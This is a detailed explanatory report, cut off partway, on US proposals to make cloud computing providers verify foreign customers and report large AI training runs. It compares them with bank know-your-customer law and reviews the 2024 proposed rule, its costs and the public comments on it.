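# US customer-verification rules for cloud computing providers, modeled on banking know-your-customer law

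## Bank identity checks and the two executive orders on cloud customers

Since 2021 the US government has tried to make American companies that rent out computing power identify their foreign customers. The model is banking's know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a business to establish who its customers are before or while serving them. Donald Trump signed the first executive order on the subject, aimed at foreign hackers, on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. Joe Biden signed the second on October 30, 2023, and extended the idea to foreigners who rent American computers to train large AI models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department published one proposed rule for both orders. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and rescinded the second order that month, and later efforts used export controls.

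### Why a rented server hides an attacker

The rules concern infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means renting out processing, storage or networks on which customers run software of their own choosing. The White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), "the 2021 order" below, defines IaaS broadly. The definition includes free trials, as well as virtual private servers, where several customers share one physical machine, and "bare-metal" servers, where one customer has the machine to itself. To qualify, a service must let customers install programs that the provider did not pick in advance, which can include an operating system. An online word processor does not qualify, because the customer only uses the provider's software.

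An intruder can put that freedom to obvious use. They load their own tools onto the rented server and attack from there, and the victim sees the server's address instead of theirs. Opening the account takes little. Cloud companies told the Commerce Department that they collect no uniform set of data from new customers, though an email address and a payment method are normal, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the published text of the proposed rule. (The Bureau, BIS for short, is the Commerce agency that wrote the rule and also runs US export controls.)

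Legal process is also slow. Investigators who trace an attack to a rented server have to serve legal papers on the provider and wait for its records. By the time those arrive, the attacker may have wiped the server and rented a new one, possibly from a different American company. Foreign resellers make attackers harder to identify because they buy US cloud capacity and sell it on, so the American provider's records name only the reseller. The reseller may never have asked who its own customers were, and as BIS points out, there are then no identity records to obtain through legal process. The lack of customer records also makes it harder to identify victims and warn them.

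The share of hacking that runs through rented American servers is hard to estimate. Robert O'Brien, then the national security adviser, claimed in a White House statement on the day of signing that abuse of these services had played a role in every cyber incident of the previous four years. He named the break-ins at FireEye, a security company, and SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. The claim is hard to take literally, and he gave no count or fuller list of incidents to support it.

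### Four tools from bank regulation

The Commerce Department openly used bank rules as its model. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), an early request for comments by the department, named two sets of bank rules as "similar regulatory frameworks". Both belong to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (31 CFR 1020.220), a bank must have a customer identification program (CIP), a set of written procedures for collecting, verifying and recording customers' identities. Before opening an account, the bank must obtain the customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth. Americans must give a taxpayer number, while foreigners can give a passport number instead. The bank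 may verify the customer's identity after opening the account, as long as it does so within a reasonable time. It can use documents or other methods, such as comparing the customer's answers with a credit bureau's file. The bank needs only a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, which it forms through procedures suited to its size, location and risks. It must also decide in advance when to refuse an account because it cannot form that belief, how far the customer may use the account in the meantime, and when to close it. The bank must keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes.

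A company's name and address reveal little about who is behind it, so banks must also identify the beneficial owners of corporate customers. *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* (31 CFR 1010.230) defines these as every individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, directly or indirectly, and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. A company therefore has between one and five beneficial owners under the rule.

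Banks add together a person's indirect stakes in a customer. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) gives an example in which Companies A and B each own half of the customer. Allan owns 30 percent of the customer through Company A, which puts him above the 25 percent threshold. Betty owns the rest of Company A, which gives her 20 percent of the customer, and a third of Company B, which gives her another 16⅔ percent. Her total is 36⅔ percent, so the bank must ask about her too. Carl and Diane each own a third of Company B, or 16⅔ percent of the customer, so the bank need not ask about them.

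A company can easily have no owner who meets this test. If five partners hold 20 percent each, the company has to declare only a manager. The bank must check that the people named are who they claim to be, but it may take the customer's word that they are the owners unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on this. FinCEN eased the duty further in February 2026. Banks may now identify a company's owners when it opens its first account and need not do so again for later accounts, unless doubts arise or their own risk procedures call for it.

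Banks must also file two kinds of reports with the government. The first depends on the bank's judgment. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (31 CFR 1020.320), a bank must file a suspicious activity report when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect something wrong. Examples include money from illegal activity and a transaction with no apparent lawful purpose that the bank cannot explain after looking into it. The bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect, and it may not tell the customer. The second covers every cash transaction above $10,000, however innocent, under the Code's *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* (31 CFR 1010.311). The Code's *Filing of reports* gives the bank 15 days to send the form. Because people may try to avoid this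 report by staying just below the threshold, the Code's *Structured transactions* separately bans arranging transactions to evade it.

The fourth tool is the heaviest. Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the counterterrorism law of October 2001, now forms section 5318A of the U.S. Code's *Title 31*. It allows the Treasury Secretary to act against a foreign country, a foreign bank, a class of transactions or a type of account on finding reasonable grounds to consider it "of primary money laundering concern". The Secretary can then order American banks to take any of five special measures:

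1. keep records of the transactions concerned, or report them;
2. collect information on the beneficial owners of accounts;
3. identify the people who use a foreign bank's payable-through account, an account at an American bank that the foreign bank's own customers can draw on;
4. identify the people whose money passes through a foreign bank's correspondent account, which the foreign bank keeps at an American one to move money on their behalf;
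5. refuse such accounts altogether, or set conditions on them.

Only the fifth measure requires a full regulation. The Secretary can impose the others by order, though the order lapses after 120 days unless a rule replaces it. FinCEN still uses this power. In February 2026 it proposed a measure against MBaer Merchant Bank, and Wells Fargo informed its foreign clients in *Special Measures Messages* (2026) that it could not keep a correspondent account for MBaer. A foreign bank with such an account is much like a foreign cloud reseller, because both buy a service from an American firm and pass it on to people the firm has never met.

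### The 2021 order

Congress wrote the bank duties into statute, but Trump based his 2021 order on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president who has declared a national emergency regulate transactions with foreigners. The order used the emergency over malicious cyber activity that Barack Obama had declared on April 1, 2015, and added steps to address it. That emergency has remained in effect, and a presidential message in *House Document 119-13*, from the Congress that opened in January 2025, describes the threat as continuing.

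The choice of law shaped whom cloud providers would have to verify. A bank identifies every customer, but a cloud provider under the 2021 order would have to verify only foreign persons, meaning anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident, an American company (including its foreign branches) or a person located in the United States. In practice, the duty would also affect other customers, because a provider would have to ask all of them for some information to identify the foreign ones.

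Section 1 is the customer identification program carried over to the cloud. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose minimum standards for verifying a foreign person who opens or keeps an account, and it fixed the records that a provider would have to hold:

- the customer's name, address and national identification number;
- the means and source of payment, down to card numbers and virtual-currency wallet addresses;
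- an email address and telephone details;
- the internet addresses from which the customer reached or administered the account, with the date and time of each visit.

The bank CIP has no equivalent of the log of visits. A bank's program mostly checks identity when an account opens, whereas a log of visits could show that the account has since changed hands.

The Secretary could also exempt a provider, a type of account or a type of customer, after consulting the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs. Bank regulators have a similar power, but the suggested ground for using it here is new. A provider could qualify by following security best practices that deter abuse in ways other than identity checks. This implies that identity checks may not be the best way to find an attacker.

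Section 2 follows Section 311 closely, in places almost word for word, but keeps only the most severe type of special measure, prohibitions or conditions on accounts. It has two such measures. The first applies to a whole foreign jurisdiction. The Secretary would need reasonable grounds to conclude that a significant number of foreign persons there either resell US cloud services that hackers use or obtain such services for hacking themselves. The measure could then reach any foreign person located in that jurisdiction, with no finding against the individual customer. The drafting is a little inconsistent, because the order's description of the measure itself mentions only the resellers. The second measure applies to a named foreign person, and the Secretary would need grounds to conclude that the person has an established pattern of such conduct.

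The factors also resemble those in the bank statute. For a jurisdiction, they include evidence that hackers have bought US cloud services there, how much malicious activity comes from it, and whether it has a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States and honors American requests for information. For a person, the Secretary would compare malicious use with legitimate business and consider whether a milder measure would be enough. In choosing a measure, the Secretary would also have to consider the competitive harm to American providers, the damage to lawful trade, and the effect on national security, criminal investigations and foreign policy.

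The Secretary may not impose a special measure until 180 days after issuing final identity regulations under Section 1. Without those regulations, the order permits no special measures, however strong the evidence against a particular reseller.

The U.S. Department of Commerce missed its July 2021 deadline for proposing rules. On September 24 it published only an advance notice, in which it asked how to proceed and admitted that attackers often acquire fake names and government documents. It received 21 comments. According to BIS's summary, most commenters accepted identity checks in principle but worried about the cost. Some thought capable attackers would get around any check, and others thought the threat of special measures would send foreign customers to foreign cloud providers.

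### Section 4.2 of the 2023 order

The 2021 order has no counterpart to suspicious activity reports or cash reports, and it left information sharing with the government voluntary. Biden's order of October 2023 added a compulsory report, which is closer to a cash report because the provider did not have to suspect anything. Section 4.2(c) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose a rule requiring American providers to report whenever a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model whose abilities "could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". That phrase tied AI training to the cyber emergency of 2015, and so to the powers of IEEPA. The report had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

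The order also covered foreign resellers. American regulators cannot easily command them directly, so it placed the duties on their American suppliers. A provider would have to cut off any foreign reseller that did not report its own customers' large training runs, and would pass those reports on to the Department. Section 4.2(d) added that providers must ensure that their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign person who opens an account. The records resellers would keep are almost the same as those listed in the 2021 order, except that they omit the national identification number. The Secretary could again grant exemptions, including for a particular reseller.

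Banks delegate identity checks too, but on stricter terms. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank may rely on another institution's check only if a federal regulator supervises that institution and the institution certifies every year that it has implemented its anti-money-laundering program. A foreign cloud reseller has no such supervisor, so the American provider would have to supervise the reseller itself, with little beyond its contract to enforce the reseller's duty to check identities.

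The order left the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models are large enough to report, but it included an interim test with two conditions. First, training must require more than 10^26 operations (in effect, single additions or multiplications). Second, training must take place on a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations a second. The cluster's machines must be in a single datacenter and connected to one another, directly or through other machines, by links faster than 100 gigabits a second.

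Some arithmetic shows what this would catch. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI training chip of 2023, has a peak of roughly 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so a cluster exactly at the line has about 100,000 of them. (At 8-bit precision each chip counts for about double, and the order leaves the precision open.) Real machines fall well short of their theoretical peak, as NVIDIA's *What Is an Exaflop?* explains. Assume that the cluster manages 40 percent:

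- 10^20 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second
- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A month on such a cluster would therefore trigger a report. A cluster a fifth of the size, with 20,000 chips, would need about 145 days to perform the same 10^26 operations and could produce the same model, but the provider would not have to report it because the cluster fails the second of the two required conditions. Both runs use about 2.9 million chip-days, so they cost the same at the same hourly price per chip. A customer who wanted to finish sooner could still avoid the report by renting a cluster 1 percent below the threshold, which would take about seven hours longer than the full-sized one.

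The same order used a simpler test for the reports it required from AI developers themselves. For those, 10^26 operations were enough, whatever the cluster's capacity, and the threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. For foreign cloud customers, the drafters required both the operation count and the cluster capacity to be met, and gave no reason in the text. A customer might split a training run between two datacenters, each below the capacity threshold. Section 4.2(c) did not ban this, although bank law forbids similar splitting when the aim is to avoid a cash report. The interim test would apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set her own technical conditions.

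## What the January 2024 proposed rule would have required

The Commerce Department published its proposal on January 29, 2024, and took comments until April 29. The proposed text in the Federal Register (2024) contains eleven new sections, 15 CFR 7.300 to 7.310. They would have applied to any American person or company that offers IaaS, including American resellers, but the Bureau of Industry and Security said they would not have covered American companies' foreign subsidiaries. The bureau expected to require compliance within a year of publishing a final rule.

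Kelip Pte Ltd, a hypothetical software company in Singapore, wants to rent servers from an American provider. A year later, it will want to train a large AI model on them. Mei Tan owns 30 percent of Kelip, and nobody else owns more than 10 percent. Daniel Rao, the chief executive, owns none. Tan and Rao both live in Singapore.

### Opening the account

The provider would first have to find out whether Kelip and all of its beneficial owners are US persons. If they all were, the rule would not apply to the account. Kelip is a Singapore company, so the rule would apply. Opening the account through a Delaware subsidiary would not avoid it. The subsidiary would be a US person, but Rao would control it from Singapore, and one foreign beneficial owner is enough to bring an account under the rule. If Rao moved to California, he would count as a US person regardless of his citizenship, because the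 definition includes anyone located in the United States.

Providers could not have relied solely on a customer's claim to be a US person. The proposed rule would have required "reasonable due diligence" to check the claim, but it did not define that term. The proposal was also unclear about how much information US customers would have to provide. The rule text lists minimum data for foreign customers only, while the Bureau's explanation describes collecting the minimum data from all prospective customers and verifying only the foreign ones.

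Tan is a beneficial owner because she holds at least 25 percent of the customer. Rao probably is too, since the definition also includes any individual who "exercises substantial control" over the customer. The proposed rule does not define that phrase, and the Department asked commenters what it should mean.

Next the provider collects nearly all the details listed in the 2021 order: name, address, payment source, email address, telephone number and a log of internet protocol (IP) addresses. Kelip also has to give any other names it trades under, the places from which it will use the servers, the country whose law governs it as a company, and the names of its beneficial owners. The proposed rule lists the IP log among the items to obtain before the account opens, when there are no visits to record, so the provider would presumably start the log on the first day and keep it going.

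The same list would also apply to foreign beneficial owners. Read literally, it would require the provider to ask Tan how she pays, although Kelip pays the bill and she may never log in. The Department dropped one item from the 2021 order, the national identification number, because public comments convinced it that checking these numbers would be unduly burdensome and was not necessary to verify identity.

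The provider then verifies this information using documents, other methods or both. It might look up Kelip in Singapore's company register and examine Tan's passport. The rule does not specify which documents are acceptable, but the provider's written program must list the ones it will use and explain how it will tell whether they are valid. The checks must meet the "reasonable belief" standard that applies to banks. The provider must also have a procedure for cases where the checks on a company fail or raise doubts, under which it seeks more information about the people behind the account, such as those authorized to sign for it.

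The verification provision would have required all this to happen before the account opened. But the next provision would have required providers to set terms for customers who use an account while checks continue. The Department was apparently undecided about allowing early access at all, because it asked commenters whether it should.

If a provider could not verify a customer's identity, perhaps because a passport scan was unreadable, the proposed rule would have required it to have procedures for when to refuse, restrict or close the account, as banks must. Providers would also have had to offer some form of redress, since honest customers can fail a check and thieves can open accounts in other people's names.

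The provider would have had to keep the customer's identifying information, a copy or description of each document, the results of its other checks, and a note of how it resolved any discrepancy. Only employees who needed these records could have seen them. The records would have had to be kept for at least two years after the date the account closed "or the date the Account was last accessed". The text does not specify which date counts. If a customer last logged in during March 2026 and closed the account in January 2027, the two years could have ended in March 2028 or January 2029.

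While its account was open, Kelip would have to tell the provider when it gained a new beneficial owner, and the provider would have to recheck Kelip's information periodically.

### Foreign resellers and annual certification

Kelip might instead rent the same servers through a reseller in Malaysia. The reseller would need its own written CIP and would have to collect and verify the same information. The American provider would have to ensure that the reseller did both, and would have ten days to produce the reseller's program if the Department asked for it.

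The provider would have to take steps to close the reseller's account if it received evidence that the reseller had no working program or was not making good-faith efforts to prevent hacking. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, or if continuing would increase the risk of malicious use. That would also cut off all the reseller's honest customers, including Kelip. The Department asked how hard it would be to terminate contracts with resellers.

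Each provider would certify its program to the Department every year, and file a similar form for each of its foreign resellers. A new provider would have to file before opening its first account for a foreign customer. The Federal Register text asks for a good deal more than a signature:

- how the provider verifies identities, and how it detects hacking and large training runs;
- how many customers it has, and a list of all its foreign resellers;
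- how many foreign customers' accounts remain unverified, when each one opened, and when the provider will shut it if the checks keep failing;
- an attestation that the program meets the rule's standards.

In later years the provider would also attest that it had updated the program for new threats and counted its failed verifications. It would have to give separate notice of any material change to the program between attestations.

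The Department would use these forms to decide whom to assess. It could examine a provider every year or whenever it saw a risk, request an audit, and recommend fixes. Ignoring a recommendation would count as a reason for further scrutiny. The Department could also review particular transactions under its separate, existing powers over foreign technology deals.

### The abuse deterrence program

A provider could have avoided most of this by persuading the Secretary of Commerce that it had a good abuse deterrence program. Such a program would have relied mainly on watching for "red flags", which the rule defined as patterns or activities that indicate possible hacking. The provider would have had to identify the red flags relevant to its services, drawing on past incidents, known vulnerabilities and outside alerts. It would also have needed ways to detect them and to respond, for instance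 by contacting the customer, suspending the account or notifying the police. It would have had to update the list regularly and have its board or a senior manager oversee the program.

The rule's list of responses closely follows guidelines on identity theft that federal regulators gave banks and other creditors in 2007. That probably explains why the list includes reopening an account under a new number, which makes sense for a stolen credit card but would do little to stop a hacker who is renting a server.

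Kelip might open an account with an exempt provider using just an email address and a card. If its servers then began probing strangers' networks, the provider should detect this through its monitoring. Monitoring is probably a better defense than an identity check against a hacker with a convincing false passport, because the probing would still show up after the passport had passed the check.

In deciding on an exemption, the Secretary would consider how well the provider detects and responds to red flags, how it oversees resellers, whether it cooperates voluntarily with investigators, and whether it has joined a consortium that shares threat data while protecting privacy. An exempt provider would report changes every year, and the Secretary could revoke the exemption at any time. The proposed rule is unclear about what the exemption would cover, since one paragraph waives the CIP and certification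 duties and another also waives compliance assessments.

The exemption would not cover AI training reports, so an exempt provider could have to report the names and addresses of Kelip's beneficial owners even though the exemption excused it from collecting them.

### Reporting a large training run

A year later, Kelip signs a contract to train its model on the provider's machines. Proposed section 7.308 requires a provider to file a report whenever it has "knowledge" of a covered transaction. A transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person is covered if it "results or could result" in the training of a covered model.

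The Department took its definition of knowledge from export-control law, where it includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. The Bureau of Industry and Security said this awareness can be inferred from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts. The rule does not require providers to inspect what customers run, but a provider that rented Kelip a vast cluster of AI chips for a month and deliberately asked no questions could not safely claim it did not know.

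The text gives four examples. The first is Kelip's case, in which a foreign company signs an agreement to train a covered model on an American provider's computers. In the second, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. The American company would have to report the investment if it had reason to believe that the foreign company would use the credits to train a covered model. The report could therefore be due before the foreign company had used the cloud at all.

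In the third example, an American company is training a model for a foreign client, and the model is at first too small to report. The transaction becomes reportable once changes to the training or new findings about the model's abilities give the company reason to believe that the model will meet the conditions. In the fourth, the American company trains the client's model on machines in somebody else's building. The company doing the training, not the owner of the building, has to report.

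A provider has to report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. The definition of a transaction includes proposed ones, so the 15 days can start well before the training does. If Kelip signs on March 1 for a run starting in June, the report is due by March 16. If Kelip signs with the Malaysian reseller instead, the reseller has until March 16 to tell the American provider, which has until March 31 to tell the Department.

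The second deadline is flawed because a reseller's report could be due after the provider's own. The reseller's 15 days could start when it learned of the transaction, but the provider's 30 days would always start on the date of the transaction. A reseller that learned of a transaction on day 20 would have until day 35 to report it to the provider, whose own report would be due on day 30.

The report repeats the customer's identifying details and adds the ultimate beneficial owner. It then asks about the run:

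- the estimated number of computing operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- training practices, including the type of AI chip;
- how the customer will protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs;
- any security breach in the previous four years that exposed model weights or source code.

The provider may know the chip type and the dates, but only Kelip can describe its past breaches, so the provider would have to ask about them and then certify that the whole report was "true, correct, and complete". It would have 15 days to correct an error after learning of it, and 15 days to answer any follow-up questions from the Department. The rule would not impose a waiting period or require permission, so Kelip could start training on schedule.

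A reseller that failed to pass on such reports would first get a notice from its American provider asking it to comply. If it still did not comply, the provider would have to suspend service until the reseller gave adequate assurances.

The proposal left open which models would be covered. It defined a covered model as a large one whose abilities could help with hacking, and gave examples ranging from finding software vulnerabilities to spreading disinformation. To meet the definition, a model would also have to satisfy technical conditions that the Department would publish later in interpretive rules. Until it published them, providers would have only the 2023 order's interim test to go by. The Department suggested only one possible condition, the amount of computing used in pretraining, which is the first and usually largest stage of training. Agencies can normally issue interpretive rules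 without a comment period, so the Department could have kept up with the technology, but it could also have given little notice before changing who had to report.

### Penalties

The penalties come from IEEPA, the emergency-powers law behind both orders. A civil penalty could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a large training run, the limit would be twice the transaction's value. A run exactly at the interim threshold takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $139 million, so the provider could be fined up to $278 million for failing to report it.

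Willful violations would have been crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Violations would have included failing to maintain a customer identification program, continuing to deal with a reseller that lacked one, failing to file a required report, and making false statements to the Commerce Department. A company facing a civil penalty would have had 30 days to contest it in writing.

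### How the proposal compares with bank law

Much of the proposed identification program closely follows the bank rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, including the "reasonable belief" standard, the choice between documents and other methods of verifying identity, and the list of records to keep. The proposal is stricter than the bank rule in some respects and looser in others.

| Provision | Banks | Proposed cloud rule |
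|---|---|---|
| Whom to verify | Every customer | Foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners |
| Date of birth and identification number | Required (date of birth for individuals) | Not required |
| Payment details, email, telephone, IP log | Not required | Required |
| When to verify | Within a reasonable time after opening | Before opening |
| Beneficial owners | Individuals with 25 percent or more, plus one manager | Individuals with at least 25 percent, plus anyone with substantial control |
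| Keeping identifying information | Five years after closing | Two years after closing or last access |
| Check against government lists | Required for terrorist lists | Not required |
| Annual certification to the government | Not required | Required |

The Department most clearly loosened the identity check. Without a birth date or an identification number, a provider has less information to distinguish customers with the same name. The shorter retention period also gives investigators less time to find the records.

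The cloud proposal's ownership duties are stricter than those for banks. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, banks need not identify the owners of many kinds of customer, including companies that have registered shares with the US securities regulator. The proposal has no such exemptions, and it does not let providers rely on a company's own statement about who owns it, as banks usually may. However, the bank definition expressly includes indirect ownership, while the cloud definition uses only the words "owns or controls".

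The bank rule and the proposed cloud rule each list four matters that a firm's procedures should address when it cannot verify a customer. The first three are nearly the same, but the fourth is when to file a suspicious activity report in the bank rule and redress for customers in the cloud rule. The proposal contains no general duty to report suspected hackers, although a provider would have to report malicious activity it discovered when acting against a reseller. The Department did ask whether providers should submit their red flags to the government, which would have come closer to the bank system.

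The AI training report is much more like the banks' cash report than their suspicious activity report, because size triggers it regardless of motive. Kelip's provider would have to report even a model meant for translating legal contracts if the model met the technical conditions. The training report also has the same 15-day deadline as the cash report. A suspicious activity report depends on the bank's judgment and stays secret from the customer. The training report could hardly be kept secret, since the provider needs the customer's help to fill it in.

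The proposed reporting requirement only partly resembles the cash-reporting rule for banks. A bank teller can count cash, but a cloud provider may have to infer what a customer is doing with its chips, which is why the rule needs a knowledge standard. The banking regulation also states its cash threshold as a number, whereas the proposal left its threshold to be set later. The proposal does not copy the ban on splitting bank transactions to avoid a report. Its definition of a transaction mentions evasive arrangements only when they are designed to get around special measures. Whether Kelip could avoid a report by dividing its run between two providers would have depended on technical conditions that the Department had yet to write.

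## What companies, civil liberties groups and researchers said about the proposal

The argument over identity checks began before the Commerce Department had published a rule. In December 2022, the White House asked the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of industry executives, to study how foreign hackers abuse American infrastructure. The committee approved its recommendations on September 26, 2023 (Blumenfeld, *NSTAC report offers guidance on combating abuse of domestic infrastructure*, 2023). Critics of the proposed rule quoted the recommendations to the Department the following spring.

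### Would identity checks stop attackers?

In a working draft of *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), NSTAC concluded that making cloud providers verify their foreign customers would probably not reduce abuse by foreign hackers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud, web-hosting and domain-name companies, quoted the same words from the final version when it asked the Department to withdraw the rule.

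The hackers who worry investigators most, such as state-backed groups, are also best able to pass as Americans. They can obtain American phone numbers and postal addresses, route their traffic through American machines, or break into a server that an honest customer already rents. A rule that checks only foreigners gives them one more reason to pose as Americans. People who briefed the committee also expected that the trade in stolen identities would grow to meet the demand, and that some hackers would move to foreign providers that ignore American investigators.

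Amazon and Broadcom executives co-chaired the subcommittee behind the report, and its members included staff from Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Cloudflare. Several of these companies would have had to pay for the checks. But the subcommittee also heard from the FBI, the Justice Department and the American Bankers Association. Some officials thought standardized customer data would help them monitor threats, while another admitted to having no data on whether it would be useful. NSTAC also had little data, so its conclusion should be weighed as informed opinion. It received no rigorous study of the alternatives and found no comparison of banks with cloud companies.

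NSTAC was also assessing a somewhat different version of the rule, based on the 2021 order. That order would have had providers collect national identification numbers, and briefers complained that it did not clearly cover the customers of foreign resellers. The Department later dropped the identification numbers and the 2023 order covered the resellers, but neither change addresses hackers who have convincing American identities.

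The Department argued mainly that the rule would help trace attackers after the fact. The first purpose listed in the proposed text is to help law enforcement obtain records, so NSTAC's finding that checks would not decrease abuse does not fully address the Department's argument. Even false records can be useful. Someone who opens ten accounts under ten stolen names may reuse a payment card or phone number, which could let an investigator connect the accounts. The companies that briefed NSTAC fairly called the value of such records for investigations unproven, but they had not shown that the records would be useless.

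Stolen accounts are a harder problem for the Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a robust criminal market in cloud login details, often for dormant accounts. When a thief uses one of these accounts, the name on file is the victim's, so only the access log could help identify the thief. The Department asked whether providers should collect identity details again when a foreign person returns to an account that has been idle for more than two years. That check would miss a thief who takes over an account idle for only six months.

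The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that it lacked the data to value the rule's benefits precisely. The coalition considered this both a practical and a legal defect, because courts can strike down a rule if the agency has not justified the rule's burden.

### Monitoring as an alternative

NSTAC preferred monitoring accounts' activity over checking customers' identities. It recommended that government and industry first write down the best practices for preventing abuse, and that the Department use them as the basis for exempting providers from identity checks before requiring any new data collection. Some of the practices it proposed for resellers are simple, such as giving their administrators physical security keys and barring resellers from accepting cryptocurrency where it causes problems.

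The proposed exemption for abuse deterrence programs looks like a response to this kind of advice. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition supported it in principle but doubted that many companies would apply. The Department set itself no deadline for deciding on applications, and it could revoke an exemption at any time, with no stated grounds and no appeal. A company might therefore spend heavily on a monitoring program and still have to build the identity checks.

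The coalition also pointed out that the risk factors for an exempt program include suspicious identity documents, which a provider sees only if it collects them. A provider that collects none could presumably ignore that factor, but it would want the Department to confirm this before doing so.

### Which services count as infrastructure

The proposal covers services on which a customer can run "software that is not predefined". That describes a rented server well enough. The trouble came from the Bureau's explanation, which added three other kinds of service:

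- content delivery networks, which keep copies of a website on machines near its readers;
- proxy services, which relay traffic so that it seems to come from somewhere else;
- domain name resolution, which turns a web address into the numerical address of a machine.

The coalition objected that customers of these services do not run their own software on them. A user of a virtual private network (VPN), which may or may not count as a proxy service, typically does little more than choose a server location. The objection seems right for most of the services on the list, but it is weaker for content delivery networks, because several large ones also let customers run code on their servers.

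The Bureau reached its list by leaving out part of its own definition. The definition requires that the provider supply computing resources and that the customer be able to run software of its own choosing on them. In explaining the definition, however, the Bureau wrote that it includes every service in which a customer contracts for access to hardware that someone else controls. That explanation omits the requirement that the customer can choose what software to run, without which email and photo storage would also count.

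Some commenters wanted the definition read broadly. According to the coalition, the Motion Picture Association had argued in 2022 that it already covered web hosting, domain registration, online advertising and payment processors. Many who answered the Department's 2021 request for comments also asked for the widest possible coverage, to catch as much hacking as possible, and many wanted investigators to regain access to domain registration records. Registrars have published less about who owns a domain since European privacy law tightened, and NSTAC acknowledged that this makes it harder to link one malicious domain to others. The Department still left domain registration out because, it said, registrars supply no computing resources.

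The coalition asked the Department to exempt all mass-market services and, for the rest, to let a provider treat a customer as American if the customer signs up from an American internet address. A foreign hacker could then skip verification by connecting through a VPN server in the United States. The coalition itself had argued a few pages earlier that hackers can easily disguise their location.

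Proving that a customer is American is difficult. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group that supported the rule's aim, pointed out that few documents prove citizenship or permanent residence, and that a driver's license does not because foreign visitors can get one. It expected providers to demand passports from Americans and keep copies in case of an audit, and it asked the Department to require providers to destroy the copies promptly. This concern is a little overstated, since the proposal counts anyone located in the United States as a US person. But a provider cannot easily establish where an online customer is, so it might well ask for a passport anyway.

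### What the checks would cost

The Department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms and cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The lower count covers a core group of 25 providers. For the upper count, the Department added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers in a 2020 census count, though it said most of them probably do not resell cloud services. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought the census category for hosting and data processing, which contains more than 17,000 entities, fit the definition better.

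The Department estimated that verifying each new foreign account would take 20 minutes of a manager's time, or about $39. In response, the coalition cited a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks. The banks reported that each customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days.

These figures are probably for a different kind of work than the cloud proposal would require. Nearly all the banks had between 500 and 3,000 people on customer reviews, and most completed 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. Even with 500 staff and 4,000 reviews, the most productive combination in those ranges, a bank would complete only eight reviews per person per month. No bank could open ordinary personal accounts at that pace, so most of the reviews were presumably of business clients. Bank reviews can also include rating each client's risk and investigating riskier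 clients in depth, which the cloud proposal would not require in the same form.

The Department's $39 is not safe either. It might be generous for a person whose passport a machine can scan, but it looks far too low for a company with owners in three countries, especially as the proposal would not let providers simply accept a company's word about who owns it. For a provider that opens 100,000 accounts for foreign customers in a year, the totals are:

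| Assumed cost of a check | Total for 100,000 accounts |
|---|---|
| $39 each | $3.9 million |
| $39 for 95,000 individuals, $500 for 5,000 companies | $6.2 million |
| $500 each | $50 million |
| $4,500 each | $450 million |

The second row is an illustration with an invented mix of customers, but something like it is more plausible than the last two.

The coalition had a stronger case on volume. The Department assumed that each firm would open only 100 to 1,000 relevant accounts a year, and gave no source. Its low estimate equals 2,000 checks a year nationwide. If each of the 25 core providers opened 100,000 such accounts a year, checking them at the Department's own price would cost about $97 million, more than the $71.5 million for checks in its high estimate.

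One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller company would need a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to build an identification program. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to let American resellers adopt their supplier's program, which might save them some of that time and money. It refused to exempt small firms entirely, because hackers could then use those firms.

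The Department's estimate of the government's own costs also looks too low. It put them at $409,200, based on 500 notifications that two employees would each review for ten hours at $102.30 an hour, but those figures multiply to $1,023,000.

The estimates do not include lost customers. Briefers warned NSTAC that Chinese providers such as Alibaba and Huawei would gain most from American identity checks, particularly in emerging markets. One offered a single anecdote from experience, describing how it lost business in another country after the government there imposed similar rules, because customers did not want to hand over the information.

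### Did the Department have the power?

The most specific legal objection was that the AI training reports would conflict with the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The act bars companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from giving the government their customers' records without legal process, such as a subpoena or a court order. The few exceptions include the customer's consent and an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A provider reporting a foreign customer's training run would give the government the customer's name, address and payment details without a subpoena.

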